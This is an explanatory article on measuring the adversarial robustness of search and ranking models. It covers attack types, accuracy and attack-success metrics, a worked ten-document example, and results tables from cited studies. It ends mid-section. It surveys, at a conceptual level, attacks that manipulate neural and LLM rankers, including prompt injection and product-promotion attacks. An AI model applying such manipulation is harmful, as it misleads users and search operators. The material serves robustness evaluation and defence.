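# How to measure the adversarial robustness of ranking models

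## What does it mean to attack a ranking model, and what can be measured?

A ranking model is trained to order a list of candidate items for a query. Search engines use ranking models for web pages, shops for products, and image-search services for pictures. Item owners usually want their items near the top and can often change them. For example, a seller can retouch a product photograph, and a site owner can rewrite a page. An attack on a ranking model is a change somebody makes to an item or a query to alter the ranking. A model is robust if its ranking holds up under such changes. Researchers define "holds up" in several ways, and a model that does well by one definition can do badly by another.

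### From relevance labels to an ordered list

For each query in a training set, some documents are labeled for relevance, either with yes or no or with a grade such as 0, 1 or 2, where 0 means irrelevant. The model computes a score f(q, d) for a query q and a document d, in the notation of *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2024), a survey of the field. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows when the scores disagree with the labels. After training, the system scores every candidate document and sorts the candidates from highest score to lowest.

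A recent case shows what the loss does. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained their rankers on examples that each held a query, one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones. Write s⁺ for the score of the relevant passage and s₁ to s₇ for the others. Apart from a scaling constant, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s^{+}}}{e^{s^{+}} + e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_7}}$$

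If all eight scores are equal, the loss is log 8, about 2.08, and it falls towards zero as the relevant passage's score rises above the others. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to all eight leaves the loss unchanged. Other losses compare two documents at a time. In an example from *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020), the model returns the order a, c, b, d when b should come before c, so the training step raises b's score and lowers c's.

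Losses are called pointwise, pairwise or listwise according to how many documents they compare at once. The same words also describe how many candidates the trained model considers together when it ranks, and this second sense is the one that matters for attacks. Ai, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Groupwise Multivariate Scoring Functions Using Deep Neural Networks*, observed that nearly all ranking models of the time, whatever their loss, scored each document independently of the others in the list. Such a ranker is pointwise in this second sense. An attacker who edits three documents can move those three, but the unedited documents keep their scores and therefore their order relative to one another. If a model scores the candidates jointly, as Ai and colleagues proposed, changing one document can alter every score in the list.

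Joint ranking has since become common with large language models. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of ranker. A pointwise ranker predicts the relevance of one document at a time. A pairwise ranker picks the more relevant of two documents. A listwise ranker takes a list and writes it out in a new order. A setwise ranker picks only the best document from a set, and a sorting procedure turns many such picks into a ranking.

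Much of the variety in ranking methods comes from efforts to reduce the number of model calls. For n documents, a pointwise ranker needs about n calls, while comparing every pair takes on the order of n², as Podolak, Janićijević and colleagues note in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025). Sorting procedures save calls by skipping comparisons between documents that both clearly won't rank near the top. Longer context windows now allow the model to compare many documents in one call. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the model all 100 candidates at once, asked for the best and the worst, removed both and repeated, which gives a complete order after 50 comparisons. With this method, an edited document stays in the input until the model has placed it, so its text could affect where many of the other 99 end up.

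Running a large model over millions of documents for every query would take too much computation, so most systems work in two stages. First-stage retrieval picks a small pool, often of 100 documents. It may use a word-matching formula such as BM25, or a dense retriever, which turns the query and each passage into separate vectors and compares them. A reranker then puts the pool in its final order. An attack on the first stage tries to get a document into the pool, while an attack on the reranker tries to change the rank of a document already in it. Testing the reranker alone therefore assumes that the edited document would still have made it into the pool, which may not be true.

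### What attackers change, and what they want

Much of the work on attacking text rankers concerns edits to a document. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) sorts these attacks by the size of the edit. Some swap single words for near-synonyms, some insert a short string of words or a full sentence, and some rewrite larger parts of the text. The attacker normally has an edit budget, which limits how much they may change or how long they may search. They also want the result to read naturally, since a garbled page would put off readers and might trigger a spam filter.

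For images, the attacker's budget can be a number, such as the most that each pixel may change. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) used this limit in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* and tested their attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their model put a correct image first for 99.1% of unattacked queries. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the attack moved an image on average from the middle of the list to 2.1% of the way down. The reverse attack moved images from near the top to 93.9% of the way down. These are early results on an easy dataset, but they show that a high score on clean inputs is little evidence that a model will withstand an attack.

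Zhou and colleagues also let the attacker alter the query. In their example, an advertising company that sits between the shopper and the shop tampers with the query image to favour some products. Text queries can also be tampered with, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, tested rankers on queries with four kinds of character edit and three kinds of word edit.

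An attacker may also insert a new passage into the collection. Researchers call this corpus poisoning, but they use the term differently. Bigdeli and colleagues use it for attacks that degrade retrieval as a whole, whereas Tamber and colleagues use it for inserted passages that are meant to surface for target queries, perhaps to spread advertising or misinformation. It therefore seems safer to state separately what the attacker changed and what they wanted. *Ranked by Position* (2026) adds input order to the things an attacker can change. Listwise rerankers built on the usual left-to-right language models can return a different ranking when the same candidates arrive in a different order. All eight such rerankers in the study had this weakness, and there was no sign that it steadily shrinks as models grow.

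The most common goal of attackers in this literature is promotion, which means moving an item up the list. Demotion means moving an item down, as when a seller wants a competitor's product out of sight. Promoting an item always demotes the items it passes. A third goal is general disorder, where the attacker has no favourite item and wants the results to be worse, or different.

Disorder can also arise without anyone intending it. In *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (2018), Goren, Kurland and colleagues studied a competition in which 52 students wrote and revised documents for 31 queries over eight rounds, with bonus marks for ranking high. Each student only wanted to move their own documents up the ranking, but the share of relevant documents fell as the competition went on.

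### What a defence does

A defence is any method that keeps the ranking good when an attacker supplies some of the inputs. Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data so the model learns to score them properly. Smoothing scores many randomly altered copies of a document and combines the results. This limits the effect of a small edit and can support a proof of robustness. Detection tries to recognise edited documents, for instance by their unnatural wording, and removes them from the list.

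Any of these defences may make rankings worse when nobody is attacking. A detector can throw out a relevant document, and Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off in adversarial training between robustness and ordinary ranking quality. The trade-off is apparently not inevitable, since Tamber and colleagues found in 2026 that a combination of training methods could improve both. Still, a defence needs to be tested on clean inputs as well as attacked ones.

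### Why a classifier's robust accuracy does not carry over

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still labels correctly after the worst attack the edit budget allows. One number works well because the classifier gives each input a single label, which is either right or wrong.

A classifier's robustness for an input is the smallest change that flips the label. Goren and colleagues first adapted this to ranking as the smallest change that raises a document's score. They found that linear ranking functions, which add up weighted features, have practically no robustness under this definition, because a tiny increase in any feature with a positive weight raises the score. But a higher score doesn't always change the ranking. If three documents score 9, 7 and 4, the last can rise to 6.9 and remain last. They therefore added a pairwise definition, the smallest change that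 lifts one document above another. This is closer to what an attacker cares about, but it covers only two documents in a list that may have a hundred.

The positions in that list also differ in value. Liu and colleagues point out that clicks drop sharply further down a results page and that the usual accuracy measures look only at the first K positions. A swap at the top can therefore matter a great deal, while a swap between ranks 80 and 81 goes unnoticed. Their definition of robustness therefore specifies a metric and a cut-off K. A model is robust, within a tolerance δ, if its average on that metric differs by no more than δ between the clean and the attacked test set. A model that is robust under one metric and K may fail under another.

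Another difficulty is that there are often very few relevance labels. Wu and colleagues count an average of about 70 relevant documents per query in Robust04, a news collection, about 10 in MQ2007, a web collection, and one in MS MARCO, the large web-search dataset used in much of this research. If a reranker gets 100 candidates and only one is relevant, the other 99 can be reordered in any way, and a measure based on the labels will not change as long as the relevant document keeps its position. Even in a list of ten documents, where two are equally relevant and the other eight are irrelevant, 80,640 of the 3,628,800 possible orders put both relevant documents at the top and get the same perfect score.

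*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) proposes a single empirical robustness score that covers a set of representative attacks on image rankers. Such a score is useful for comparing defences, but readers can't tell from it whether the top results are still relevant or whose item has moved.

### Three questions about an attacked list

Most metrics in use measure ranking quality, the attacker's success, or change in the order of the list. Clean accuracy is ranking quality on unattacked inputs, judged by relevance labels, and robust accuracy is the same measure on attacked inputs. Researchers usually report the attacker's success as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated condition. To measure rank consistency, they compare the order before and after the attack and ignore the labels. Certified robustness is a stronger kind of result, a proof that no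 permitted change can alter a stated property of the ranking.

An attack can succeed without making the ranking worse for the user, for example by lifting one irrelevant document above another. Yin and colleagues therefore tested attack success and loss of ranking quality separately. Goren and colleagues concentrated on changes in the ranking and left the effect on relevance for later work.

### The ten-document example

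A small invented example lets us compute every family of metrics on the same lists. Three systems, X, Y and Z, rank ten documents for one query. Before the attack, all three return the same order, d1 to d10. Only d2 and d5 are relevant. The attacker edits d8, d9 and d10 together to try to move them up. In the table, relevant documents are in bold and edited ones are in italics.

| Position | Before the attack | System X, attacked | System Y, attacked | System Z, attacked |
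|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | *d10* | d1 | d1 |
| 2 | **d2** | d1 | **d2** | **d2** |
| 3 | d3 | **d2** | d3 | d3 |
| 4 | d4 | d3 | d4 | d4 |
| 5 | **d5** | d4 | **d5** | **d5** |
| 6 | d6 | **d5** | d6 | *d10* |
| 7 | d7 | d6 | *d8* | *d9* |
| 8 | d8 | d7 | *d9* | *d8* |
| 9 | d9 | *d8* | *d10* | d6 |
| 10 | d10 | *d9* | d7 | d7 |

In system X, d10 moves from last place to first and every other document drops one place, including d8 and d9, which the attacker had also edited. In system Y, the three edited documents move above d7 and keep their own order. In system Z, they move above both d6 and d7 and reverse their order, so d8 stays in eighth place. The seven unedited documents keep their original relative order in all three lists, so a pointwise ranker could have produced any of these results.

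## How accurate is the ranking before and after an attack?

Researchers compute clean and robust accuracy by applying the same label-based measure to the list before and after the attack. The result depends on the measure they choose.

### Four measures with a cut-off

Let R be the number of documents labelled relevant to a query, and r_K the number of those that appear in the first K positions. Then

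$$\text{Recall@}K = \frac{r_K}{R}, \qquad \text{Precision@}K = \frac{r_K}{K}$$

Recall@K and Precision@K don't depend on the order within the first K results, so a relevant document can drop from first place to fifth without changing Recall@5 or Precision@5. Even a perfect ranking can have low Precision@K. If a query has only one relevant document, Precision@10 can't exceed 0.1.

The reciprocal rank is 1/p if the first relevant document stands at position p and p is at most K, and zero otherwise. MRR@K, the mean reciprocal rank, is its average over a set of queries Q:

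$$\text{MRR@}K = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \text{RR@}K(q)$$

Reciprocal rank counts only the first relevant document, so the second relevant document could fall from position 3 to position 90 without changing the score. The score is also more sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. A fall from first to second place lowers it by 0.5, compared with 0.011 for a fall from ninth to tenth.

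For nDCG@K, the normalised discounted cumulative gain, each relevant document adds its grade divided by a number that grows with its position. With yᵢ as the grade of the document in position i,

$$\text{DCG@}K = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{y_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}K = \frac{\text{DCG@}K}{\text{DCG@}K \text{ of the best possible order}}$$

Some researchers use 2^yᵢ − 1 as the numerator, which gives the same result when labels are binary. Of the four measures, only nDCG@K depends on the grades and positions of all relevant documents in the first K, though it still ignores everything below position K.

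The survey by Liu and colleagues gives a general formula for such measures. It multiplies the label of each of the top K documents by a weight that depends on the document's position, then adds up the results. (Reciprocal rank fits this formula only if a query has a single relevant document, because the sum would otherwise include the later relevant ones.) An irrelevant document has label 0 and adds nothing at any position, so an attacker who promotes one lowers the score only by pushing relevant documents down.

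### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the drop

In the ten-document example, the relevant documents d2 and d5 are at positions 2 and 5 before the attack. The reciprocal rank is 1/2 and Recall@5 is 1. DCG@5 is 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂6, or 1.018. The best possible order would put them at positions 1 and 2, for a DCG@5 of 1.631, so nDCG@5 is 1.018/1.631, or 0.624.

In system X, the attack pushes the two relevant documents to positions 3 and 6. Only d2, at position 3, is still in the top five. It adds 1/log₂4 = 0.5 to the DCG, so nDCG@5 is now 0.307.

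| Measure | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, system X | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 33% |
| Recall@5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% |
| Precision@5 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 50% |
| nDCG@5 | 0.624 | 0.307 | 0.317 | 51% |

The absolute drop is the clean score minus the attacked score, and the relative drop is that difference divided by the clean score. Systems Y and Z keep all their clean scores because d2 and d5 did not move, so both drops are zero. By these measures the attack had no effect on Y or Z, even though d10 climbed four places in Z.

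Papers calculate the change in accuracy differently. Wu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their "drop rate" is normally negative, and a value closer to zero means a more robust model. Liu and colleagues define robustness using the absolute value of the difference, so a rise in score under attack counts against a model as much as an equal fall.

The relative drop also depends on when the scores are averaged. Wu and colleagues average the scores over all queries before computing the drop. Suppose an attack lowers the reciprocal rank of one query from 1 to 0.5 and leaves another at 0.1. The average falls from 0.55 to 0.30, a relative drop of 45%. Computing the drop for each query first gives 50% and 0%, which average to 25%. The second method is also undefined for any query with a clean score of zero, since it divides by that score.

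### The choice of K

System X shows how much depends on the cut-off. Nothing changes from row to row in this table except K.

| K | Recall@K, clean and attacked | nDCG@K, clean and attacked | Relative drop in nDCG@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.387 and 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.387 and 0.307 | 21% |
| 5 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.624 and 0.307 | 51% |
| 10 | 1 and 1 | 0.624 and 0.525 | 16% |

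The drop jumps whenever the attack pushes a relevant document across the cut-off, which happens here at K = 2 and K = 5. Averaging over thousands of queries smooths the jumps, but a document that falls just below rank K still stops counting toward the score. *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (2026), which measures how writing errors in queries affect product search, sets the reciprocal rank to zero when the target product falls outside the range counted for a given system. With a range of ten, falling from tenth to eleventh place lowers the score by 0.1, about nine times as much as falling from ninth to tenth. With a longer range, the same fall from tenth to eleventh would lower it by only 0.009.

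A sensible K is the number of results that the user will see or the next stage will process. For a shopper, that may be five or ten. First-stage retrieval passes its results to a reranker, so Recall@100 makes sense if the pool holds 100 documents. Recall@100 is useless for evaluating the reranker itself, since reordering those documents doesn't change which ones are in the pool.

### Which items the attacker edits

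Robust accuracy also depends on how many candidate documents the tester edits. According to Liu and colleagues, researchers usually target a sample of the documents in each query's list, and the sample size varies. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023), for example, tested rankers on lists with nine edited documents each.

To see what the number does, take a list of 100 with its one relevant document in first place, and suppose that each edited document has a 10% chance of overtaking it, independently of the others. With m edited documents and a chance s, the expected reciprocal rank is

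$$\frac{1-(1-s)^{m+1}}{(m+1)\,s}$$

The relative drop in accuracy depends on how many documents the tester edits, even when the ranking model and its weakness to any single edit stay the same. Editing one document gives a score of 0.95, a 5% drop. Editing nine, perhaps one from each block of ten between ranks 11 and 100, gives 0.65, a 35% drop. Editing all 99 irrelevant candidates gives 0.10, a 90% drop.

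Editing a single item simulates one dishonest seller among honest ones. Editing every irrelevant candidate is closer to a stress test, because if everybody optimised their pages, the relevant pages would be edited too. Robust accuracy figures from two papers are comparable only if the papers edit the same number of items from the same part of the list.

### What missing labels hide

MS MARCO has only one labelled document per query, so other documents that answer the query just as well count as irrelevant. If an edited document pushes one of these out of the top results, users lose a good result but the score stays the same.

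Suppose that d6 in the example is also relevant but nobody labelled it. In system Z, the attack moves d6 from position 6 to position 9. With the existing labels, Recall@8 is 1 before and after the attack. If d6 were labelled relevant, Recall@8 would fall from 1 to 2/3.

Missing labels can also make an attack look more damaging than it is. If d10 is a good answer that nobody labelled, its promotion in system X is partly an improvement, but the score reflects only the drops of d2 and d5. The score can be similarly misleading when the attacker rewrites much of a document, because the edited version normally keeps the original's label even if it no longer fits.

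A measure can be insensitive even when labels are plentiful. Wu and colleagues report that 1,113 of the 1,279 documents in the collection built from the student ranking competition are relevant, so almost any order of them gets a high score.

### The 2021 comparison of ranking models on attacked queries

The study by Wu and colleagues is still useful because it covers three generations of ranking models. QL (query likelihood) and BM25 are probabilistic formulas based on exact word matches. Prank, RankSVM and LambdaMART are learning-to-rank models that combine hand-designed features. The other six are neural, including BERT and ColBERT, which start from a pre-trained language model.

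Each model reordered 100 MS MARCO documents per query. For the character attack, the researchers picked a random word and added, removed, replaced or swapped letters. They left the first and last letters unchanged so that people could still read the word. A stronger version added a second edit of the same kind. For the word attack, they inserted, removed or replaced one word. Since the edits were random, the results measure robustness to typing errors better than robustness to an attacker who searches for the most harmful change.

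The table gives MRR@100 on the original queries and after two character edits. The absolute drops follow from the two scores.

| Model | Type | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QL | probabilistic | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.101 | 45.4% |
| BM25 | probabilistic | 0.261 | 0.145 | 0.116 | 44.4% |
| Prank | feature-based | 0.231 | 0.122 | 0.109 | 47.3% |
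| RankSVM | feature-based | 0.254 | 0.136 | 0.118 | 46.4% |
| LambdaMART | feature-based | 0.271 | 0.210 | 0.061 | 22.5% |
| DSSM | neural | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.001 | 0.9% |
| Duet | neural | 0.139 | 0.131 | 0.008 | 5.9% |
| Conv-KNRM | neural | 0.172 | 0.136 | 0.036 | 20.8% |
| DRMM | neural | 0.134 | 0.083 | 0.051 | 38.0% |
| BERT | neural, pre-trained | 0.280 | 0.138 | 0.142 | 50.8% |
| ColBERT | neural, pre-trained | 0.336 | 0.164 | 0.172 | 51.2% |

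Wu and colleagues attribute much of this to how the models split up words. DSSM breaks each word into short runs of letters, so a misspelled word still shares most of its pieces with the correct one. BM25 and QL need an exact match, so they miss a misspelled word completely. BERT and ColBERT split an unfamiliar spelling into several fragments, which may spread the effect of the misspelling. The word attack gave similar results, with relative drops of 1.0% for DSSM, 8.4% for LambdaMART, 31.0% for BERT and 33.9% for ColBERT.

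Their suggested explanation for LambdaMART, that it benefits from the context of the whole list, is less convincing because only its training loss compares whole lists. The trained model scores one document at a time.

Two of the published drop rates don't match the scores printed beside them. For ColBERT after one character edit, the published drop is 26.1%, but the scores (0.3360 before and 0.2605 after) give 22.5%. For BM25 under the word attack, the published drop is 24.3%, but the scores give 26.7%. The ColBERT discrepancy affects the order, since ColBERT is slightly less robust than BM25 (23.3%) by the published rate but slightly more robust by the recomputed one.

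The order of the models also depends on whether the attacker edits queries or documents. When documents were edited, BM25 and QL were the most stable and LambdaMART was the least, but that test measured how much the ranked list changed, not its accuracy.

### Why neither number is enough alone

DSSM is the most robust model in the table by relative drop, but it ranks tenth of eleven by robust accuracy. ColBERT has the largest drop but the second-best robust accuracy, behind LambdaMART. A user who mistypes a query would get better results from ColBERT than from DSSM, even though ColBERT loses half its score.

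The drop is misleading because a model that ranks badly can't get much worse. If one of the 100 candidates is relevant, a program that shuffles them has an expected reciprocal rank of about 0.05. No edit can lower that, so its drop is zero. But poor accuracy on clean queries doesn't fully explain DSSM's small drop. DRMM was almost as inaccurate on them and still lost 38%, so DSSM's letter-based matching probably gave it some resistance too.

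*Hypencoder Revisited* (2026) compares Hypencoder, which generates a small neural network for each query to score documents, with models that score a document by a simple product of two vectors. On misspelled queries, the simpler models lost a smaller share of their clean scores. They are therefore less sensitive to typos, but we can't tell from relative drops alone which model returns the better list for a misspelled query.

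Robust accuracy alone has the opposite fault, since it mixes ranking quality with resistance to attack. Suppose one model scores 0.40 on clean inputs and 0.30 under attack, while another scores 0.30 on both. Their robust accuracy is equal, but the attack hurt only the first. Anyone testing a defence needs to see that difference. But a user should prefer the first model, because it scores higher on clean inputs and the same under attack.

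When two models trade places under attack, the choice depends on how common attacks are. If a share a of queries is attacked, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-a)\times\text{clean accuracy} + a\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

In the 2021 figures, ColBERT is more accurate than LambdaMART until about 59% of queries contain two character edits, and less accurate above that share. DSSM is less accurate than ColBERT at every share.

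For a defended model, the drop in accuracy can be measured from either its own clean score or the original model's. If a defence lowers clean accuracy from 0.40 to 0.38 and an attack then lowers it to 0.36, the drop is 5% from the first baseline and 10% from the second. The 5% figure leaves out the accuracy lost to the defence. In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured that loss separately for two smoothing defences on MS MARCO. Their own method lowered MRR@10 and nDCG@10 by 1% to 2% on clean inputs, and an older one lowered them by roughly 3% to 5%.

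### What newer studies add to the 2021 results

No study seems to have repeated the 2021 comparison like for like. Newer studies use other models, measures and datasets, so they update it only in part. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests dense retrievers on five kinds of query change but leaves BM25 out of that part. With one misspelled keyword per MS MARCO query, Contriever, an older BERT-style retriever, lost about 42% of its nDCG@10. Three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models lost 6% to 12%, and two language-model retrievers trained for reasoning tasks lost about 27%. The weakness of pre-trained models to typos thus looks much smaller in some recent systems.

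Replacing a word with a synonym lowered every model's ranking accuracy in that study by 22% to 27% on MS MARCO, while paraphrasing the query lowered it by 13% to 20%. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) also found that word-level noise did more harm than paraphrasing. Query length may matter, because a long query has more words left to match when one changes. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where queries average 17.6 words, compared with 6.0 in MS MARCO.

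No model is the most robust to every kind of change. In *Out of Style* (2025), typos reduced Contriever's Recall@5 by 22.2% and ModernBERT's by 14.8%, but on queries with altered grammar ModernBERT lost slightly more, 20.1% against Contriever's 19%. BM25 ignores word order, so changing the order of words in a query had little effect on it in *On the Robustness of Generative Information Retrieval Models* (2024), while the dense and generative models lost accuracy.

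It is still unclear whether typos hurt BM25 or neural retrievers more, and the answer can depend on how one measures the drop. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) reports Recall@5 for BM25 and for BGE, a dense retriever, before and after inserting typos at a 10% level. The drops below are calculated from those scores.

| Dataset | Retriever | Clean Recall@5 | Recall@5 with typos | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
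|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | BM25 | 35.9% | 25.9% | 10.0 points | 27.9% |
| NQ | BGE | 64.6% | 50.0% | 14.6 points | 22.5% |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8% | 54.3% | 6.5 points | 10.6% |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.8% | 62.9% | 8.9 points | 12.4% |
| BioASQ | BM25 | 45.2% | 35.9% | 9.3 points | 20.5% |
| BioASQ | BGE | 36.1% | 30.4% | 5.6 points | 15.6% |

On NQ, a set of web search questions, BM25 is the more robust retriever by absolute drop and BGE by relative drop. On HotpotQA, BM25 has the smaller drop by both measures, but BGE still finds more of the relevant passages after the typos. On BioASQ, a biomedical collection, BGE has the smaller drop by both measures, but BM25 has the higher Recall@5 with or without typos.

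## When does an attack count as a success?

In the ten-document example, the accuracy scores of systems Y and Z miss the places that the edited documents gained. Researchers usually capture such gains with an attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of attempts that meet the success condition}}{\text{number of attempts}}$$

An attempt is usually one edited document for one query. Papers define success differently, and the definition greatly affects the success rate. For one attack in *Led to Mislead*, the success rate is 99.3% if any rise in rank counts and 10.7% if the document has to reach the top ten.

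### Success conditions and their formulas

Suppose the attacker edits m documents for a query. Let rᵢ be the position of document i before the attack and rᵢ′ its position afterwards, with 1 as the top. The symbol 𝟏[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The easiest condition to meet is any rise in rank:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{rise}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[r_i' < r_i]$$

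*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines the success rate as the share of edited documents that moved up by at least one place. It calculates this rate for each query and then averages over the queries. The result can differ from the rate for all edits pooled together only if some queries have more edited documents than others. For example, if the single edit for one query succeeds and all nine edits for another fail, the average over queries is 50%, while the pooled rate is 10%.

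A stricter condition is entry into the first K positions:

$$\text{ASR}_{K} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[r_i > K \text{ and } r_i' \le K]$$

*EMPRA* requires the document to start outside the top K and end up inside it, as in this formula, while *Led to Mislead* requires only that it end up inside. The two definitions give the same result if every target starts below position K. But when a tester reuses the same targets on another ranker, that ranker may already place some of them in its top 50, and the looser definition counts those as successes even if the edit did nothing.

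Setting K to 1 gives the share of documents that reach first place. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed to put a product first in lists ranked by a language model, but measures success by the product's mean position. The mean gives little information about how often the product came first. For coffee machines ranked by Llama-3.1-8B, the mean was 3.26. In a list of ten, the product could have come first in about 75% of runs and last in the rest, or it could have never come first.

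Xing and colleagues expected a mean position of 5.5 without an attack, the middle of a list of ten. This is exact only if every product takes a turn as the target, so measuring the baseline would be safer. On GPT-5.1, a much larger model, the attacked products averaged 5.76, slightly worse than the baseline, though the researchers describe the attack as still partly effective there.

A document that the attacker writes from scratch has no starting position, so it can't rise. For such documents, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, ask how many helpful documents the new one outranks. With n helpful documents d⁺ and m new documents d̃, and f(q, d) as the ranker's score, the mean help-defeat rate is

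$$\text{MHDR}(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(q,\tilde d_j) > f(q,d_i^{+})]$$

The score is the number of pairs in which the new document outranks a helpful one, divided by the total number of pairs, m × n. A new document that outranks nine of ten helpful documents scores 0.9. Bigdeli and colleagues also state a stricter aim, to outrank every helpful document, which the same document fails to meet. Either version needs a baseline, because harmful documents written by ordinary people also outrank some helpful ones when nobody is attacking.

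An attacker may also want one edit to work for many related queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, count a document as a success at level α if it rises for at least a share α of the queries in a group:

$$\text{QSR@}\alpha = \frac{\text{edited documents that rise for at least a share } \alpha \text{ of the group}}{\text{edited documents}}$$

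On groups of 20 queries built from MS MARCO, one baseline attack scored 94.9% at the 50% level, 87.9% at the 75% level and 33.9% at the 100% level. Only 4.3% of its documents reached the top ten. The 100% level is harder to meet with larger groups because the edit must work for every query. If an edit has a 95% chance of working for each query, independently of the others, it has a 74% chance of working for all six queries in a group of six, but only a 36% chance of working for all 20 in a group of 20. That may be why the same attack scored higher at the 100% level, 50.8%, on a second dataset, where groups averaged about six queries.

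### The same attack under each condition

In the ten-document example, the attacker edits d8, d9 and d10, so each measure below has a denominator of three, except the help-defeat rate. Its denominator is six because it pairs each edited document with each of the two helpful documents, which here are the relevant documents d2 and d5. The last row gives the average number of places gained, counting a fall as a negative gain.

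| Measure | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rise | 1/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Entry into the top 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching first place | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean help-defeat rate | 2/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average places gained | 7/3 | 1 | 2 |

If any rise counts as a success, Y is the least robust system and X the most robust. Ranking the systems by the average number of places gained reverses the order, because one document in X climbs nine places while the other two each drop one. A site owner who wants to know how often an edit helps at all would look at the first row. A search company would probably care more about the second and third rows, since few users look at position 7.

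The example has only one query, so to apply the group measure, suppose the three attacked lists came from one ranker answering three related queries. Then d8 would rise for one query, d9 for two and d10 for all three. QSR would be 2/3 at the 50% level and 1/3 at the 100% level.

The results also depend on whether the tester edits several documents together or one at a time. Edited documents in the same list compete for positions, so one that would have risen alone may not rise if another passes it. If system Z is a pointwise ranker, each of its three edited documents would reach position 6 when edited alone. All three would then count as rises, with an average gain of three places, compared with two rises and an average gain of two places when they are edited together. In system Y, editing one document at a time would increase the average gain from one place to two.

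### How far a document moves and how much it changes

Papers often report other measures alongside the success rate, such as the average boost and the score boost. The average boost is the mean number of places gained, rᵢ − rᵢ′. The score boost is the mean rise in the ranker's score f(q, d). It is unsuitable for comparing two rankers because it depends on the scale of their scores. Multiplying every score by ten would make the score boost ten times larger without changing any rankings.

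*One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these for attacks that change a single word. It counts any rise in rank as a success and tests one edited document at a time. The queries come from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and two rerankers each order 100 candidates per query. For comparison, the paper includes PRADA, an older attack that swaps several words for near-synonyms. The table gives the results on 43 queries from 2019, using the strongest of the paper's three one-word attacks.

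| Reranker | Attack | Any rise | Average boost | Score boost | Words changed | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | PRADA | 96.7% | 17.8 | 1.98 | 12.3% | 0.87 |
| BERT | one word | 91.0% | 13.0 | 1.61 | 1.5% | 0.97 |
| monoT5 | PRADA | 69.8% | 11.6 | 1.39 | 9.7% | 0.89 |
| monoT5 | one word | 65.2% | 11.8 | 1.53 | 1.2% | 0.97 |

On monoT5, PRADA succeeds more often, but the one-word attack moves documents slightly further and raises their scores more. On BERT, PRADA would look like the stronger attack if we ignored the number of words changed, but it edits about eight times as much text. The weakest of the three one-word attacks raised between 31% and 54% of documents, depending on the reranker and the query set.

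Karmakar and colleagues also introduced the interval success rate, which is the any-rise rate for documents that start in a given range, such as positions 21 to 30:

$$\text{ISR}(I) = \frac{\text{edited documents that start in } I \text{ and rise}}{\text{edited documents that start in } I}$$

The researchers left out the top ten documents because these have little room to rise. Documents that started at roughly positions 40 to 80 were the most vulnerable. They suggest that documents near the top already score close to the maximum, while those near the bottom are too far off topic for one word to help. An overall success rate therefore depends partly on which positions the tester samples. If an attack succeeds 80% of the time in the middle of the list and 40% elsewhere, its overall rate can be anything from 40% to 80%.

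### Documents that start at the bottom

Starting position has a much larger effect in *Led to Mislead*. For each query, a reranker ordered 1,000 candidates, and the researchers attacked five documents from positions 51 to 100 and the last five in the list. The very last document can only move up, so counting any rise as a success is almost meaningless for the last five.

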